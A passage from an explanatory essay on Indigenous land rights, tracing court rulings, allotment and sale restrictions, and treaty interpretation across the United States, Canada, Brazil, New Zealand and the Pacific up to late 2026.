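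The court ruled against them by five votes to three. It held that occupancy gave a tribe a right against everyone except the United States. Unless Congress had confirmed the tribe's right to hold the land permanently, by a treaty or statute for example, the government could end the occupancy and owe nothing. Singer, in *Indian Title*, quotes the court's conclusion about such land, "This is not a property right", beside its own words of 1835, when it had called Indian occupancy "as sacred as the fee simple of the whites". (Fee simple is full ownership.)

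The potential cost to the government may help explain the change. Government lawyers had warned that similar claims already pending could cost $9 billion with interest, and the court mentioned the figure in a footnote. The footnote does not prove that cost motivated the decision, and the majority also relied on *Johnson*. But concern about the federal budget in 1955 was comparable to Marshall's earlier concern about settlers' titles.

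Alaska Natives still had land claims after losing in court. When a huge oilfield was discovered at Prudhoe Bay in 1968, companies wanted to build a pipeline across land whose ownership was still disputed. Congress settled the claims in 1971 for the money and land described earlier. The claims had been too weak to win compensation in court, but they could still delay a valuable project, which made them worth paying to settle.

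### Canada from Calder to Cowichan

Like Australia, British Columbia long denied that Aboriginal title existed, and it had made few treaties as a colony. The Nisga'a people challenged this denial in *Calder v. British Columbia* (1973). Six of the seven judges of the Supreme Court of Canada accepted that title could arise from a people's occupation of land before colonisation, but they split three to three on whether the Nisga'a title had since been extinguished. The seventh judge rejected the case on a procedural point, so the Nisga'a lost. The federal government nevertheless began to negotiate land claims, because it could no longer be confident of winning the next case.

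In *Delgamuukw v. British Columbia* (1997), the Supreme Court of Canada held that Aboriginal title is a collective right to the exclusive use of land, not merely a right to hunt or fish there. The holders can sell the land only to the Crown, and cannot use it in ways that would destroy their connection with it. The court also told trial judges to give proper weight to oral history, which mattered greatly to peoples without written deeds. But it ordered a new trial instead of deciding who held the land.

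The Tsilhqot'in became the first people in Canada to win a declaration of Aboriginal title in *Tsilhqot'in Nation v. British Columbia* (2014), which covered about 1,750 square kilometres. The court accepted that a semi-nomadic people could hold title to a wide territory if it had used the land regularly and controlled access to it, rejecting the province's argument that title should extend only to intensively used sites such as villages. Because the constitution has protected Aboriginal rights since 1982, governments must now get the title holders' consent to use the land or justify overriding them. The ruling did not decide what happens when Aboriginal title and private title cover the same land, because the Tsilhqot'in had left privately owned land out of their claim.

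In *Cowichan Tribes v. Canada* (2025), after a trial of more than 500 days, the Supreme Court of British Columbia declared that the Cowichan held Aboriginal title to roughly 800 acres in Richmond, near Vancouver, around the site of a former village. The Crown had granted the land to private buyers in the nineteenth century. The judge declared most of the titles held there by the city and the federal government defective and invalid, but suspended that declaration for 18 months, a period due to end in February 2027. The Cowichan had not asked the court to cancel private owners' titles, but the judge held that the province must negotiate with the Cowichan over them.

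Private landowners objected strongly because they had bought property relying on a provincial register that treats a registered title as conclusive, and they had not been parties to the trial. Some feared that banks would stop lending against their land. One large owner, Montrose Properties, asked for the trial to be reopened so that it could be heard. The Cowichan replied that their dispute was with governments, not with their neighbours. Canada, British Columbia, Richmond and two other First Nations appealed. The central issue is whether Aboriginal title can continue on privately owned land and, if so, what rights the private owner has.

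The landowners have a reasonable complaint, since most did nothing wrong and could not have discovered the problem from the register. But the Cowichan could make the same complaint about the original grants. Compensation from the Crown would be fairer than making either side bear the whole loss, although taxpayers would pay for it. The case tests the limit that Marshall set in 1823 more directly than any earlier Canadian ruling.

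### A test in the Amazon

Historical cases rarely show what would have happened to the same land without recognition. Kathryn Baragwanath and Ella Bayi came closer to showing this in *Collective property rights reduce deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon* (*PNAS*, 2020). Brazil recognises Indigenous territories in stages, from the first studies of an area to a final presidential decree and registration. Baragwanath and Bayi consider a territory's rights full only after the decree. They used satellite data for 1982 to 2016 to compare forest just inside each territory's border with forest just outside it, before and after the decree. Land on both sides of a border should be similar in most other ways, so a difference that appears only after the decree is probably due to the decree.

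Full rights reduced deforestation inside the border by about two-thirds, but territories still waiting for the decree showed no such effect. This evidence suggests that incomplete recognition gave little protection against loggers and ranchers, perhaps because the police and courts had no clear boundary to enforce.

The result applies most directly to land near the borders, and some of the clearing may have moved elsewhere. The timing of the decrees may also have biased the result if presidents tended to approve territories just as enforcement was improving. *Indigenous land rights and deforestation* (Ariel BenYishay and colleagues, 2017) studied a Brazilian programme that formalised Indigenous territories and found no effect on forest loss. The two studies used different comparisons and periods, so they do not necessarily contradict each other, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

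Deforestation is only an indirect measure of whether a people keeps its land. In Brazil, the federal government owns Indigenous territories even when the people living there have "full" rights. Those rights give them permanent possession and exclusive use of the land's surface resources, but they cannot sell the land. If Baragwanath and Bayi are correct, a right of occupancy can protect land well when the state marks and enforces its boundaries.

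## Land lost through lawful sale, tax and division

The people of Brazil's Indigenous territories cannot sell their land, which may help explain why they still have it. Land is *alienable* if its owner can sell or mortgage it, or if a creditor or tax collector can seize it for a debt, and *inalienable* otherwise. A people can lose nearly all its alienable land even if every transfer is legal. A law that makes land alienable can still look like a benefit, because most owners want the power to sell.

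Suppose a people owns 1,000 plots, and each year 3% of the remaining owners sell to outsiders because of a bad harvest, an illness or a tax bill. After 50 years about 220 plots are left. Each seller may have had a good reason and got a fair price. But the land rarely comes back, because the outsiders are richer and the sellers have spent the money. Each sale also shrinks the territory of the seller's neighbours, who had no say in it.

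Several tribes had laws to prevent such losses. The Cherokee and Creeks required their national councils' permission for any land sale and executed some prominent leaders who broke this rule, according to ICT's *How US Allotment Policy Devastated Native Lands*. As late as the 1880s, these rules supported large cattle ranches and many small farms in what is now Oklahoma.

### The Dawes Act, step by step

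Allotment, the division of reservations into individual plots, became national policy with the General Allotment Act of 1887, or Dawes Act. *History of Public Land Law Development* attributes the Act to an alliance between reformers, who thought private farms would assimilate Indians into American society, and westerners, who wanted the land for settlers.

The president first chose a reservation and ordered a survey. The Act, reproduced in the National Archives' *Dawes Act (1887)*, gave each head of a family 160 acres, each single adult or orphan 80, and each other child 40. Members could choose their plots, but after four years a government agent could choose for anyone who had not.

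The government could then buy the remaining "surplus" land and open it to settlers. If a tribe had 500,000 acres and its members were due 200,000, the surplus was 300,000, so tribes whose numbers had been reduced by disease and war stood to lose the most. The Act required the tribe's consent to the sale, but after *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) Congress no longer needed it. The Treasury held the purchase money, which Congress could spend on the tribe's "education and civilization".

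The members' own plots had more protection. The United States held each one in trust for 25 years, during which any sale was void and the state could not tax the land. The owner would then receive a *fee patent*, the document that gave full ownership. Congress weakened this protection in 1902, when it let heirs sell inherited plots with official approval, and again in 1906, when the Burke Act allowed the Secretary of the Interior to issue a fee patent early to anyone he judged "competent".

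Few owners had much reason to want a fee patent. An agent in South Dakota remarked in 1912 that asking for one was evidence of incompetence, because the owner could use trust land just as well and paid no tax on it. *I Didn't Know That a Patent Was a Dangerous Thing* (McMillen 2025) describes how officials gave out the patents anyway. By 1908 the Indian Office knew that 60% of recipients had lost their land, yet in 1917 it announced that it would issue patents automatically to everyone of half or less Indian ancestry. Between 1906 and 1920 it issued more than 32,000 patents, covering 4.2 million acres, and forced about 10,000 of them on their recipients.

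A fee patent made the land taxable, and many owners had little cash. Suppose a plot is worth $1,600 and the county taxes it at 2%, or $32 a year. The owner borrows each year's tax at 10% interest, adds the interest to the loan, and can borrow up to half the plot's value. After thirteen years the debt is about $785, and the next tax bill takes it past the $800 limit. The owner must then sell, even though the borrowed money went only to taxes. A Kiowa woman named Tsomah described much the same sequence in 1928. She had not wanted her patent, could not pay the taxes, and sold the land to cover them and her other debts.

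Three Coeur d'Alene landowners in Idaho, Philip Wildshoe, Morris Antelope and Anasta Smo, refused to accept the patents or pay the taxes. In *United States v. Benewah County* (1923), an appeals court largely accepted their argument that freedom from tax during the trust period was a property right that the government could not remove without their consent. The ruling could have helped thousands of others, but the commissioner of Indian affairs, Charles Burke, decided that anyone who had accepted a patent and then mortgaged or sold the land had waived the right. This excluded most of the people who needed the remedy, since they had usually lost their land through a mortgage or sale.

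Indian landholdings fell from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended allotment and extended the remaining trusts indefinitely. The Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History* attributes 60 million acres of the loss to surplus land and 27 million to the later laws that let individual plots pass out of Indian hands, which leaves about 3 million acres unexplained. Two-thirds of the lost land went before any tribal member had a plot to sell, so bad decisions by individual owners cannot have been the main cause.

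### Sixty-four owners of one plot

Plots that stayed in trust had a different problem, *fractionation*, in which ownership splits among ever more heirs. Suppose the owner of 160 acres has four children, and each child and grandchild also has four. Each of the 64 great-grandchildren then inherits one sixty-fourth of the whole property, not a separate 2.5-acre plot. If the land rents for $1,600 a year, each receives $25.

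Agreeing on how to use the land also becomes hard. If every owner must consent to a lease, and each is 95% likely to do so independently of the others, four owners will all consent 81% of the time, but sixty-four will do so less than 4% of the time. Congress has since lowered the share of owners who must consent.

Heirs with full title usually avoid splitting ownership into small shares by selling the land and dividing the money, or one heir takes out a mortgage and buys out the rest. Dippel, Frye and Leonard (2020), in *Property Rights without Transfer Rights*, point out that heirs to trust land can do neither. The average trust plot now has 13 claimants. In 1987 one 40-acre tract on the Lake Traverse reservation had 439 owners, a third of whom received less than five cents a year in rent. The Cobell lawsuit, over the government's handling of income from such land, led to a programme to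 buy up these tiny shares.

Requiring every heir to agree to a decision may leave land idle, but a family may lose its land if any one heir can force a sale. Under the 1902 law, a single "competent" heir could demand the sale of a whole allotment, according to a 1935 government report quoted by the Indian Land Tenure Foundation.

### New Zealand and Hawaii

In New Zealand, Māori lost land quickly even when private buyers could compete for it. Acts of 1862 and 1865 suspended the sole-buyer rule, but Māori could sell to private buyers only after the Native Land Court had converted their customary ownership into a Crown title. Under the 1865 Act the court normally put at most ten names on a title, even when hundreds of people had rights in the land. Many Māori expected those named to act as trustees for the rest, but in law they were outright owners who could sell without asking anyone.

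Proving ownership could put people in debt. A single claimant could bring land before the court, and everyone else with an interest had to attend or risk losing their rights, because the judges considered only the evidence presented to them. Owners paid for surveys, court fees, and food and lodging during hearings that could last months. Storekeepers gave them credit and later took payment in land. Ten owners received title to the Heretaunga block in Hawke's Bay in 1866, and by 1870 they had sold it, largely under pressure from creditors.

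An Act of 1873 replaced the ten-owner rule with a list of every owner. But each owner now had a separate interest, so a buyer could approach them one at a time, and the interests were divided into smaller shares as the owners' children inherited them. Māori land fell from about 21 million acres in 1860 to 11 million in 1891 and 7 million in 1911. The government also confiscated land during and after the wars of the 1860s, so the court was not the only cause of the loss.

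Hawaii was still an independent kingdom when it made a similar change. In the Māhele ("division") of 1848, King Kamehameha III and about 250 chiefs divided the land between them. The Kuleana Act of 1850 then allowed commoners to own the plots they farmed, if they had filed a claim, obtained a survey and produced witnesses. They received about 29,000 acres, less than 1% of the islands. Many also bought government land, so commoners owned more than this in total. But another law of 1850 let foreigners buy land too, and sugar planters eventually acquired much of it.

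Banner argues in *Possessing the Pacific* that Hawaii's rulers expected a foreign power to annex the islands and wanted titles that the new government would respect. When the United States annexed Hawaii in 1898, it left private titles alone but took over about 1.8 million acres of Crown and government land. Alienable private title can therefore survive a change of government better than public ownership does, though it doesn't protect the owner from creditors.

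### Fiji and Tonga

Fiji's first resident British governor, Arthur Gordon, arrived in 1875 and stopped further land sales to settlers. The colony recognised earlier purchases covering roughly a tenth of the land, and most of the rest remained the inalienable property of Fijian clans. The historian Peter France argued in *The Charter of the Land* (1969) that customs had varied, that some chiefs had sold land freely, and that Gordon's officials had largely invented this uniform system of clan ownership. If France is right, the ban on sales protected Fijian land but did not follow Fijian custom.

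A later governor reopened sales in 1905, and the British government stopped them again within a few years. Since 1940 a board has leased land on the clans' behalf, often to farmers descended from indentured Indian labourers. Until 2011 chiefs received a large fixed share of the rents, which left less for ordinary clan members. The tenants had less security than the clan members. When many 30-year leases began to expire in 1997, clans often refused to renew them, and thousands of tenant families had to leave their farms.

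Tonga's constitution of 1875 bans the sale of land. The king and nobles hold estates, and the law entitles every Tongan man to a plot of about eight acres from the age of sixteen. One heir, normally the eldest son, inherits the whole plot, so ownership is not split among many heirs. But women have much weaker rights to land, and there are no longer enough plots for every man. Tonga is also weaker evidence for a ban on sales than it looks, because the country kept its own government throughout and no foreign officials could lift the ban.

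### What a ban on sale costs

Owners who cannot sell their land usually cannot borrow against it either, because a bank cannot seize it if they fail to repay. Without a loan, they may be unable to build a house or buy equipment. Palm Springs, California, is an unusually good place to test the effect of such restrictions, because similar land there came under different property rules. In the nineteenth century, the federal government divided the area into one-mile squares and gave them alternately to a railroad and the Agua Caliente tribe.

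In *Checkerboards and Coase*, Akee (2009) found that in 1960 homes on the tribe's trust land were worth only 19% as much as homes on land with full title. Leases there had once been limited to five years, too short for anyone to build on. Congress raised the limit to 25 years in 1955 and to 99 years in 1959, when it also made it easier to take land out of trust and sell it. By 2004 homes on trust land were worth 87% as much as the others. About half of the homes Akee sampled on the tribe's original squares were still on trust land, so longer leases had achieved a good deal without land sales.

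Palm Springs is a rich resort, and a long lease on a remote ranch would attract fewer developers. The 1960 figure also comes from a single downtown square. Some members lost part of the benefit to court-appointed guardians and conservators, who took large fees from them until a newspaper exposed the practice in the 1960s.

Dippel and colleagues studied the same question on reservations across the western United States. They used satellite images to compare plots still in trust with plots that had gained full title by 1934. In 2012, owners or tenants were cultivating 28% of the land with full title and 11% of the trust land. Much of this gap came from location and soil, and it shrank to about 4.5 percentage points when they compared only plots within the same two-by-two-mile area. A later version of the study covered about 91,000 parcels, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's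 *Property Rights, Land Use, and Economic Development* (2023). In that version, plots with full title had 35% more land in cultivation and were 13% more likely to have buildings on them.

Officials might have given full title to the best farmers, whose descendants would have done well anyway. Dippel and colleagues checked this using owners' years of birth. Younger children had received their plots later, which left less time to convert them to full title before 1934. Each year's delay lowered the chance of full title by 1.8 percentage points, and an owner's year of birth should have little other effect on how people use the land eighty years later. This method gave an estimated benefit about twice as large, so favouritism probably did not create the gap.

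The gap was wider where more banks had opened nearby and smaller on plots less exposed to fractionation. This suggests that title matters partly because it helps owners get credit and avoid divided ownership. Dippel and colleagues estimate that full title would add between $973 and $4,765 to the value of an acre.

However, the study tracks plots of land rather than the families who owned them. If a family lost its farm in a tax sale in 1915 and the buyer's descendants now grow wheat there, the farm still counts as a success for full title. The results are good evidence that land produces less when nobody can sell it, but they cannot show whether the original owners would have been better off with the right to sell.

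*Land quality, land rights, and indigenous poverty* (Leonard, Parker and Anderson, 2020) comes closer to that question by comparing Native incomes on reservations between 1970 and 2010 with each reservation's share of prime farmland. Better land goes with higher incomes across US counties, but the relationship across reservations was U-shaped, and those with middling land had the lowest incomes. The government had mostly left the poorest land under tribal control, and much of the best land had passed into full private ownership. Middling land was more likely to remain in individual trust, where it became fractionated. When the paper controls for fractionation, better land again goes with higher incomes.

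Reservations with land of middling quality may differ in other ways, such as distance from cities, and a map of incomes today omits families who left after losing their land. But both studies suggest that holding land in individual trust combines the disadvantages of the alternatives. Dippel and colleagues found that even tribally owned land was used more intensively than individual trust land, though they do not claim that tribal ownership caused the difference.

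### Restraints that protect without trapping

A restriction on sale protects the group if it stops members in difficulty from permanently transferring land to outsiders. It avoids trapping those members if they can still raise money from the land or leave it to someone able to use it.

| Arrangement | Can outsiders acquire the land permanently? | How can holders raise money from it? | What happens when a holder dies? |
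|---|---|---|---|
| US plot with full title | Yes | Sale, mortgage or lease | Heirs can sell or buy one another out |
| US plot in individual trust | Rarely, and with federal approval | Mainly leases, with federal approval | Heirs usually share the undivided plot |
| Fijian clan land | No | Leases through a board | The clan still owns it |
| Tongan plot | No | Leases and limited mortgages | One heir normally takes the whole plot |

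Long leases come closest to passing both parts of the test. If investors value money a year from now 5% less than money today, the right to get land back after 99 years is worth less than 1% of the land's price. An owner could therefore sell a 99-year lease for almost as much as the land itself, and the land would still return to the group. But the group must be able to enforce that return even when other people's homes stand on the land. The Seneca Nation's 99-year leases on the city of Salamanca, New York, expired in 1991. Most residents stayed under new leases at much higher rents, and the federal and state governments paid the Seneca $60 million to compensate for past low rents.

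Members could also sell land to one another. Mexico's land reform of 1992 at first let farmers in agrarian communities sell only within the community, and since 1993 New Zealand has required owners of Māori land to offer it to relatives before outsiders. But sellers may get a lower price this way. If outsiders would pay 100 and the richest member can pay only 40, the seller gives up 60. A fund that matched outside offers would spread that loss over everyone who benefits from keeping the land in the group.

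Who can lift the restraint also matters. Under the Burke Act, officials who answered to the settlers' government held that power and used it against owners who objected. Tribes have reasons to be more careful, but giving them control also has risks. Frye and Parker (2021), in *Indigenous Self-Governance and Development on American Indian Reservations*, found that reservations with more autonomy from federal oversight had incomes 12–15% higher in 2016, but their incomes also varied more, with a greater risk of doing badly.

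## Treaties

A *treaty* is a binding agreement between two governments or peoples, made with the consent of both. By signing one, the stronger side accepts, at least for that purpose, that the weaker population has leaders who can speak for it and something of its own to give up. The ban on selling trust land, by contrast, was a rule that Congress had made on its own, so officials could lift it under the Burke Act against the owner's wishes.

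Like a treaty, a contract rests on consent, but its parties normally live under one legal system, whose courts can enforce it against either party. In a grant, one side hands over something it owns, and the recipient gets only what the document lists. A statute is a command from one legislature, which can later repeal it.

In the United States, a treaty is also domestic law. Article VI of the Constitution makes treaties supreme law, along with the Constitution itself and acts of Congress (Deloria, Lomawaima and colleagues, *Unfolding Futures*, 2018), so a judge can apply one directly. In Britain and most of its former colonies, governments can sign treaties, but judges will not enforce them until a legislature writes them into a statute.

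### Rights a people never gave up

A typical land treaty had one section in which a tribe ceded a large tract and another that set aside a smaller area for the tribe's own use, according to the Chinook Nation's *Did You Know…*. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Winans* (1905) is the leading case against the view that the government took all the land and then gave the smaller area back as a gift.

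The Yakama, in what is now Washington State, ceded most of their land under a treaty that took effect in 1859. They kept a right, shared with the territory's citizens, to fish at their "usual and accustomed places". Landowners on the Columbia River later shut the Yakama out and installed fish wheels, which turn in the current and scoop out salmon. The trial judge considered shutting them out lawful because he thought the Yakama had the same right to fish as any other citizen who owned no land on the bank.

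The U.S. Supreme Court replied that the Yakama would have had that much without a treaty. In its view, they had given rights to the United States, not received them, and the treaty was "a reservation of those not granted". On this reading, a tribe keeps every right it did not give up, including rights the treaty doesn't mention, which it would not have if the government had granted its rights.

The fishing right also bound later owners of the land, so the Yakama could cross private property to reach the river. The landowners argued that the fish wheel was a legitimate improvement on older equipment, as the combine harvester was on the sickle. The justices agreed that settlers could use better equipment than a spear or net, but ruled that this did not entitle them to occupy the fishing place alone.

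In *Winters v. United States* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a tribal water right that no document mentioned. In 1888 the Gros Ventre and Assiniboine had ceded a large area of Montana and kept the Fort Belknap reservation, where the land was too dry to farm without irrigation. Settlers upstream later diverted the Milk River and argued that the tribes had given up the water along with the land, since the ceded land was just as dry. The court admitted that the agreement could support either inference, but it thought the tribes were unlikely to have kept farmland and given away the water that made it useful. It held that they had reserved enough water for irrigation and that they still had this right after Montana became a state in 1889.

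How much water a tribe can take depends on the date of its right as well as on having one. Under the usual rule in the western states, the earliest user has the strongest claim. Suppose a river carries 100 units of water and settlers start taking 90 of them in 1895. If a tribe's right dates from when it begins irrigating in 1905, it gets at most 10. If the right dates from 1888, the tribe can take the 40 it needs, leaving 60 for the settlers.

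### How courts read the words

US courts interpret Indian treaties under special rules known as the Indian canon of construction. *Indian Canon Originalism*, a law review note, dates these rules to an 1832 Supreme Court decision. Judges ask how the Indian signers would have understood the words, using the history of the negotiations as well as the text. If real doubt remains, they resolve it in the tribe's favour.

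Courts read unclear treaty terms in the tribes' favour partly because American officials drafted the treaties, in English. Courts likewise read an unclear insurance policy against the insurer, who wrote it. In the Pacific Northwest, Governor Isaac Stevens had the treaties explained in Chinook Jargon, a trading language of a few hundred words. Voices of the Pacific Northwest's *Treaty Making* quotes the writer Richard Kluger, who found no evidence that anyone had shown the tribes the terms of Stevens's first treaty before the signing.

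The rules can decide a case. The Yakama treaty also reserved a right to travel on public highways in common with other citizens, which could be read as merely letting the Yakama drive on the same roads as everyone else. In *Washington State Department of Licensing v. Cougar Den* (2019), a Yakama company relied on evidence that the signers had understood this right as freedom to take goods to market. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the company was exempt from a state tax on fuel it brought in by road. The dissenters thought the tax applied to fuel rather than to travel.

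However, the rules do not let judges ignore clear wording. The Klamath of Oregon had an exclusive right to fish on their reservation, and in 1901 they ceded land that a faulty survey had left outside it. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that they had kept no special right to hunt or fish on the ceded land, because the earlier treaty tied the right to the reservation.

### Settlers the government could not stop

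A favourable reading of a treaty does little to protect a people whose neighbours ignore the treaty. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights*, a chapter of the book *Becoming Nations Again*, describes how often this happened in the 1780s. In the Treaty of Fort Stanwix (1784), four nations of the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, ceded land because they had sided with Britain in the Revolution. The treaty guaranteed the land of the Oneida and Tuscarora, who had fought for the Americans. Similar treaties with other tribes followed, but settlers moved onto the guaranteed land. General Josiah Harmar evicted some settlers, but more came. Kentucky militiamen killed a Shawnee chief who was carrying an American flag and a copy of his treaty.

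The national government had good reason to keep its treaties. Henry Knox, the secretary of war, wrote in 1787 that its finances left it "utterly unable to maintain an Indian war" with any prospect of success. George Washington thought buying land would cost less than fighting for it. But settlers were the ones breaking the treaties. The government had little power over the states that encouraged them, so its promises did not protect Native nations from the settlers.

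The Constitution of 1788 addressed this weakness by giving the federal government authority over Indian affairs, the power to tax and the means to raise an army. These powers made federal treaties easier to keep, because the government could have removed the settlers, but also easier to break, because it could defeat the tribes. Washington did not expect the tribes to survive the spread of settlement, so promising them annual payments forever seemed cheap.

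### Harder terms and the end of treaty-making

In *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012), the political scientist Arthur Spirling measured how treaty terms changed as the United States grew stronger. The study covers almost 600 documents signed between 1784 and 1911, including some that never took full effect and agreements made after formal treaty-making ended. Spirling used a computer program to compare the wording of every pair of documents, then placed each document on a scale according to how similar it was to the others. Spirling read well-known treaties to interpret the scale and found that documents near one end demanded much more land and resources from the tribes than those near the other. Spirling therefore called the scale "harshness" and tracked its average over time.

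The terms of US treaties with American Indians became harsher in the 1820s, as Spirling (2014) explains in a summary, *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*. A constitutional change in 1871 had little effect. Spirling concludes that when one side has overwhelming economic and military power, specific institutional arrangements make little difference to what the weaker side gets.

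That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. The change of 1871 altered which American politicians had a say in the agreements, and nearly all of them answered to voters who wanted land. It did not give tribes a court, an ally or a veto, so it is not evidence of what those would have achieved. The study also measures the terms tribes agreed to, not whether the United States kept them. The Yakama treaty dates from the harsh period and took most of the tribe's land, but its fishing clause still became valuable fifty years later. Some of the measured change could also reflect new standard legal wording rather than different terms, although Spirling checked the measure against the words the treaties used.

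The study is still good evidence that treaty terms reflect the parties' relative power when the treaty is made. It is consistent with the count of treaties and battles described earlier, in which fighting replaced bargaining after about 1830.

The change of 1871 came from a quarrel within Congress. Only the Senate approved treaties, and members of the House of Representatives resented having to vote the money for them without a say. Congress therefore declared that no tribe "shall be acknowledged or recognized as an independent nation" with whom the United States could make a treaty, but agreed to honour about 368 treaties already ratified (American Indian magazine's *1871* quotes the act). Officials went on negotiating "agreements", which both houses approved, and the old treaties kept the force of law, according to *Treaties and Treaty Making*. The Fort Belknap agreement in *Winters* was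 one of these later agreements.

### Two texts of the Treaty of Waitangi

Britain made a single treaty with the chiefs of New Zealand. British officials wrote it in English, and the missionary Henry Williams and his son translated it into Māori overnight. More than 500 chiefs signed it in 1840, starting at Waitangi in February, and all but 39 of them signed the Māori text. Jose reports in *New Zealand's government introduces bill to reinterpret founding document* that the treaty's interpretation still guides legislation and policy.

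| Subject | English text | Māori text |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Chiefs cede "sovereignty" to the Queen | Chiefs give the Queen *kāwanatanga*, or governorship |
| Land and possessions | Māori keep undisturbed possession of their lands, forests and fisheries | Chiefs keep *tino rangatiratanga*, or full chieftainship, over lands, villages and *taonga* (treasured things) |
| Land sales | The Crown has the exclusive right to buy before anyone else | Chiefs agree to sell land to the Crown, but the exclusive right is much less clear |
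| Status | Māori gain the rights of British subjects | Much the same |

A chief who relied on the Māori text could reasonably think that the governor would control the settlers and that chiefs would go on governing their own people. Williams had helped translate a declaration of independence in 1835 that used *mana*, a much stronger word, for sovereign authority. Chiefs would have been less likely to sign away their *mana*. In 2014 the Waitangi Tribunal, a commission of inquiry into Māori claims, found that those who signed in February 1840 had not ceded sovereignty, but the government still says the Crown has it.

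The legal historian Ned Fletcher has argued that the English and Māori texts of the Treaty of Waitangi are closer in meaning than they look, because the British officials who drafted the English text expected Māori to keep governing themselves under the Crown. If Fletcher is right, the later colonial government departed from both texts. The difference between them would matter less under the American rules for interpreting treaties with Native nations, since a judge would start from what the chiefs understood.

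### From nullity to settlement

New Zealand's courts took the opposite approach. In 1848 Ngāti Toa, a tribe near Wellington, gave land to the Anglican Church for a school. The Crown confirmed the gift with a formal grant, but the church never built the school. Wi Parata, a Māori politician, sued to get the land back. In *Wi Parata v Bishop of Wellington* (1877), Chief Justice James Prendergast called the Treaty of Waitangi "a simple nullity" as a transfer of sovereignty, because in his view Māori had no government capable of ceding it. He also held that courts could not question the Crown's dealings with customary Māori land.

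Later judges rejected some of this reasoning, but in 1941 the Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court, confirmed that courts could enforce treaty rights only if Parliament had put them into a statute. The legal scholar Luke Fitzmaurice-Brown explains in Te Ao Māori News' *As damaging as the treaty principles bill* (2026) that much of this rule still applies, so the treaty's legal force depends heavily on clauses in other laws.

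New Zealand's Parliament set up the Waitangi Tribunal in 1975, the year of a large Māori march to the capital over land losses. The tribunal hears claims that the Crown has broken the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi, and it can consider both the Māori and English texts. At first it could examine only events from 1975 onwards, which excluded nearly all the land losses. In 1985 Parliament allowed it to examine events back to 1840. Its findings are mostly recommendations that the government may reject.

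One sentence in a statute then made the treaty enforceable. In 1986 the government planned to move millions of hectares of public land into state-owned companies, which could sell it. That sentence, in the State-Owned Enterprises Act, provided that nothing in the Act allowed the Crown to act inconsistently with the treaty's principles. The Act protected land already under claim, but not land that Māori might claim later. If a company sold such land to a private buyer, the Crown could no longer return it to Māori.

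The New Zealand Māori Council sued, and in 1987 all five Court of Appeal judges ruled in its favour in what is known as the Lands case. They held that the treaty was like a partnership, in which each side must act reasonably and in good faith, and that the Crown could not transfer the land without a system to protect claims. Parliament created one in 1988. Companies could still sell the land, with a notice on its title, but the tribunal could order the Crown to take it back for Māori, which is one of the tribunal's few binding powers.

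The tribunal's reports and the Crown's new legal risk led to negotiated settlements. In 1994 the government proposed a limit of NZ$1 billion for all historical claims, which Māori widely rejected. Waikato-Tainui settled for $170 million in 1995 and Ngāi Tahu for the same amount in 1998. Both agreements provided for further payments if the total for all tribes passed $1 billion in 1994 dollars, which it later did. By the mid-2020s the total was somewhat under $3 billion, or about 2% of one year's government spending.

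Estimates of what Ngāi Tahu lost run from about $12 billion to more than $20 billion, so the original payment was roughly 1% of the loss. These estimates are rough because they depend on whether one uses the land's value when the Crown took it or its value today, with cities built on it. But the settlements also included apologies, the return of some places and rights to buy Crown property, and Ngāi Tahu has since built net assets of more than $1.5 billion. The compensation is a small part of the loss on any estimate, but it was large enough to make some tribes important investors.

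### The treaty in late 2026

The treaty's force in court comes mostly from statutes, so an ordinary majority in Parliament can reduce it. Parliament put the treaty's principles into law in 1975 without defining them, according to the New Zealand Parliament's *Principles of the Treaty of Waitangi Bill* (2026). In November 2024, David Seymour, leader of the small ACT party, introduced a bill to define them, subject to a referendum. One of his definitions, printed in Te Ao Māori News' *Revealed* (2024), gave Parliament full power to make laws. Another largely limited any distinct Māori rights to those in treaty settlements.

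Supporters argued that voters, not judges, should decide what the principles mean, and that all citizens should have the same rights. Opponents replied that one party to an agreement was rewriting it by majority vote. Tens of thousands of people marched on Parliament, and in April 2025 members rejected the bill by 112 votes to 11.

The governing coalition had also agreed to review references to the treaty's principles in legislation, a less conspicuous change that has gone further. In 2025 Parliament removed school boards' duty to "give effect" to the treaty, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Tribunal says education treaty overhaul may be worse than treaty principles bill* (2026). In February 2026 the Cabinet decided to change treaty clauses in 18 statutes, repealing some and reducing others to a duty to "take into account" the treaty, according to the Waitangi Tribunal's (2026) summary of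 an urgent inquiry.

Officials who must "give effect to" treaty principles have to act on them, while officials who must only take the principles into account can consider them and then decide against them. In 2018 the Supreme Court of New Zealand relied on a "give effect to" clause when it ordered officials to reconsider a tour company's permit to use islands near Auckland.

The Waitangi Tribunal found in July 2026 that the Cabinet had broken the treaty's principles by acting without good evidence or meaningful engagement with Māori, and it asked the government to stop. 1News' *'Prejudice': Tribunal finds reforms breach multiple Treaty principles* (2026) reports that Paul Goldsmith, the justice minister, denied that the changes weakened treaty obligations and said the law needed consistent wording. Parliament has used several phrases over the years, so consistency is a reasonable aim, but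 it does not explain why the government chose a weaker phrase as its standard. By September the government had three new bills aimed at treaty references, according to Tukaki's *Mad End-of-Term Tiriti Dash* (2026).

Settlements have continued, and the New Zealand Parliament's *Ngā Hapū o Te Iwi o Whanganui Claims Settlement Bill* (2026) became law on 10 September. Before the November election, ACT promised to end the tribunal's power over present-day claims and later close it (Manza, *New group 'Queen Victoria's pledge' launches in response to tiriti breaches*, 2026). The coalition won 65 of 130 seats, one short of a majority, according to Inquisitr's *New Zealand PM Luxon's coalition falls a seat short of majority* (2026). It needs the support of the centrist Opportunity Party to stay in power, which could give that party, with seven seats, considerable influence over the treaty clauses.

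### Whether treaties are worthless without force

The Yakama in 1905, the Puget Sound tribes in 1974 and Māori in 1987 all won important cases under old treaties, though none of them posed a military threat at the time. But most of the nineteenth century supports the view that a treaty is only as good as the force behind it. Māori, for example, lost most of their land while the Treaty of Waitangi was in existence.

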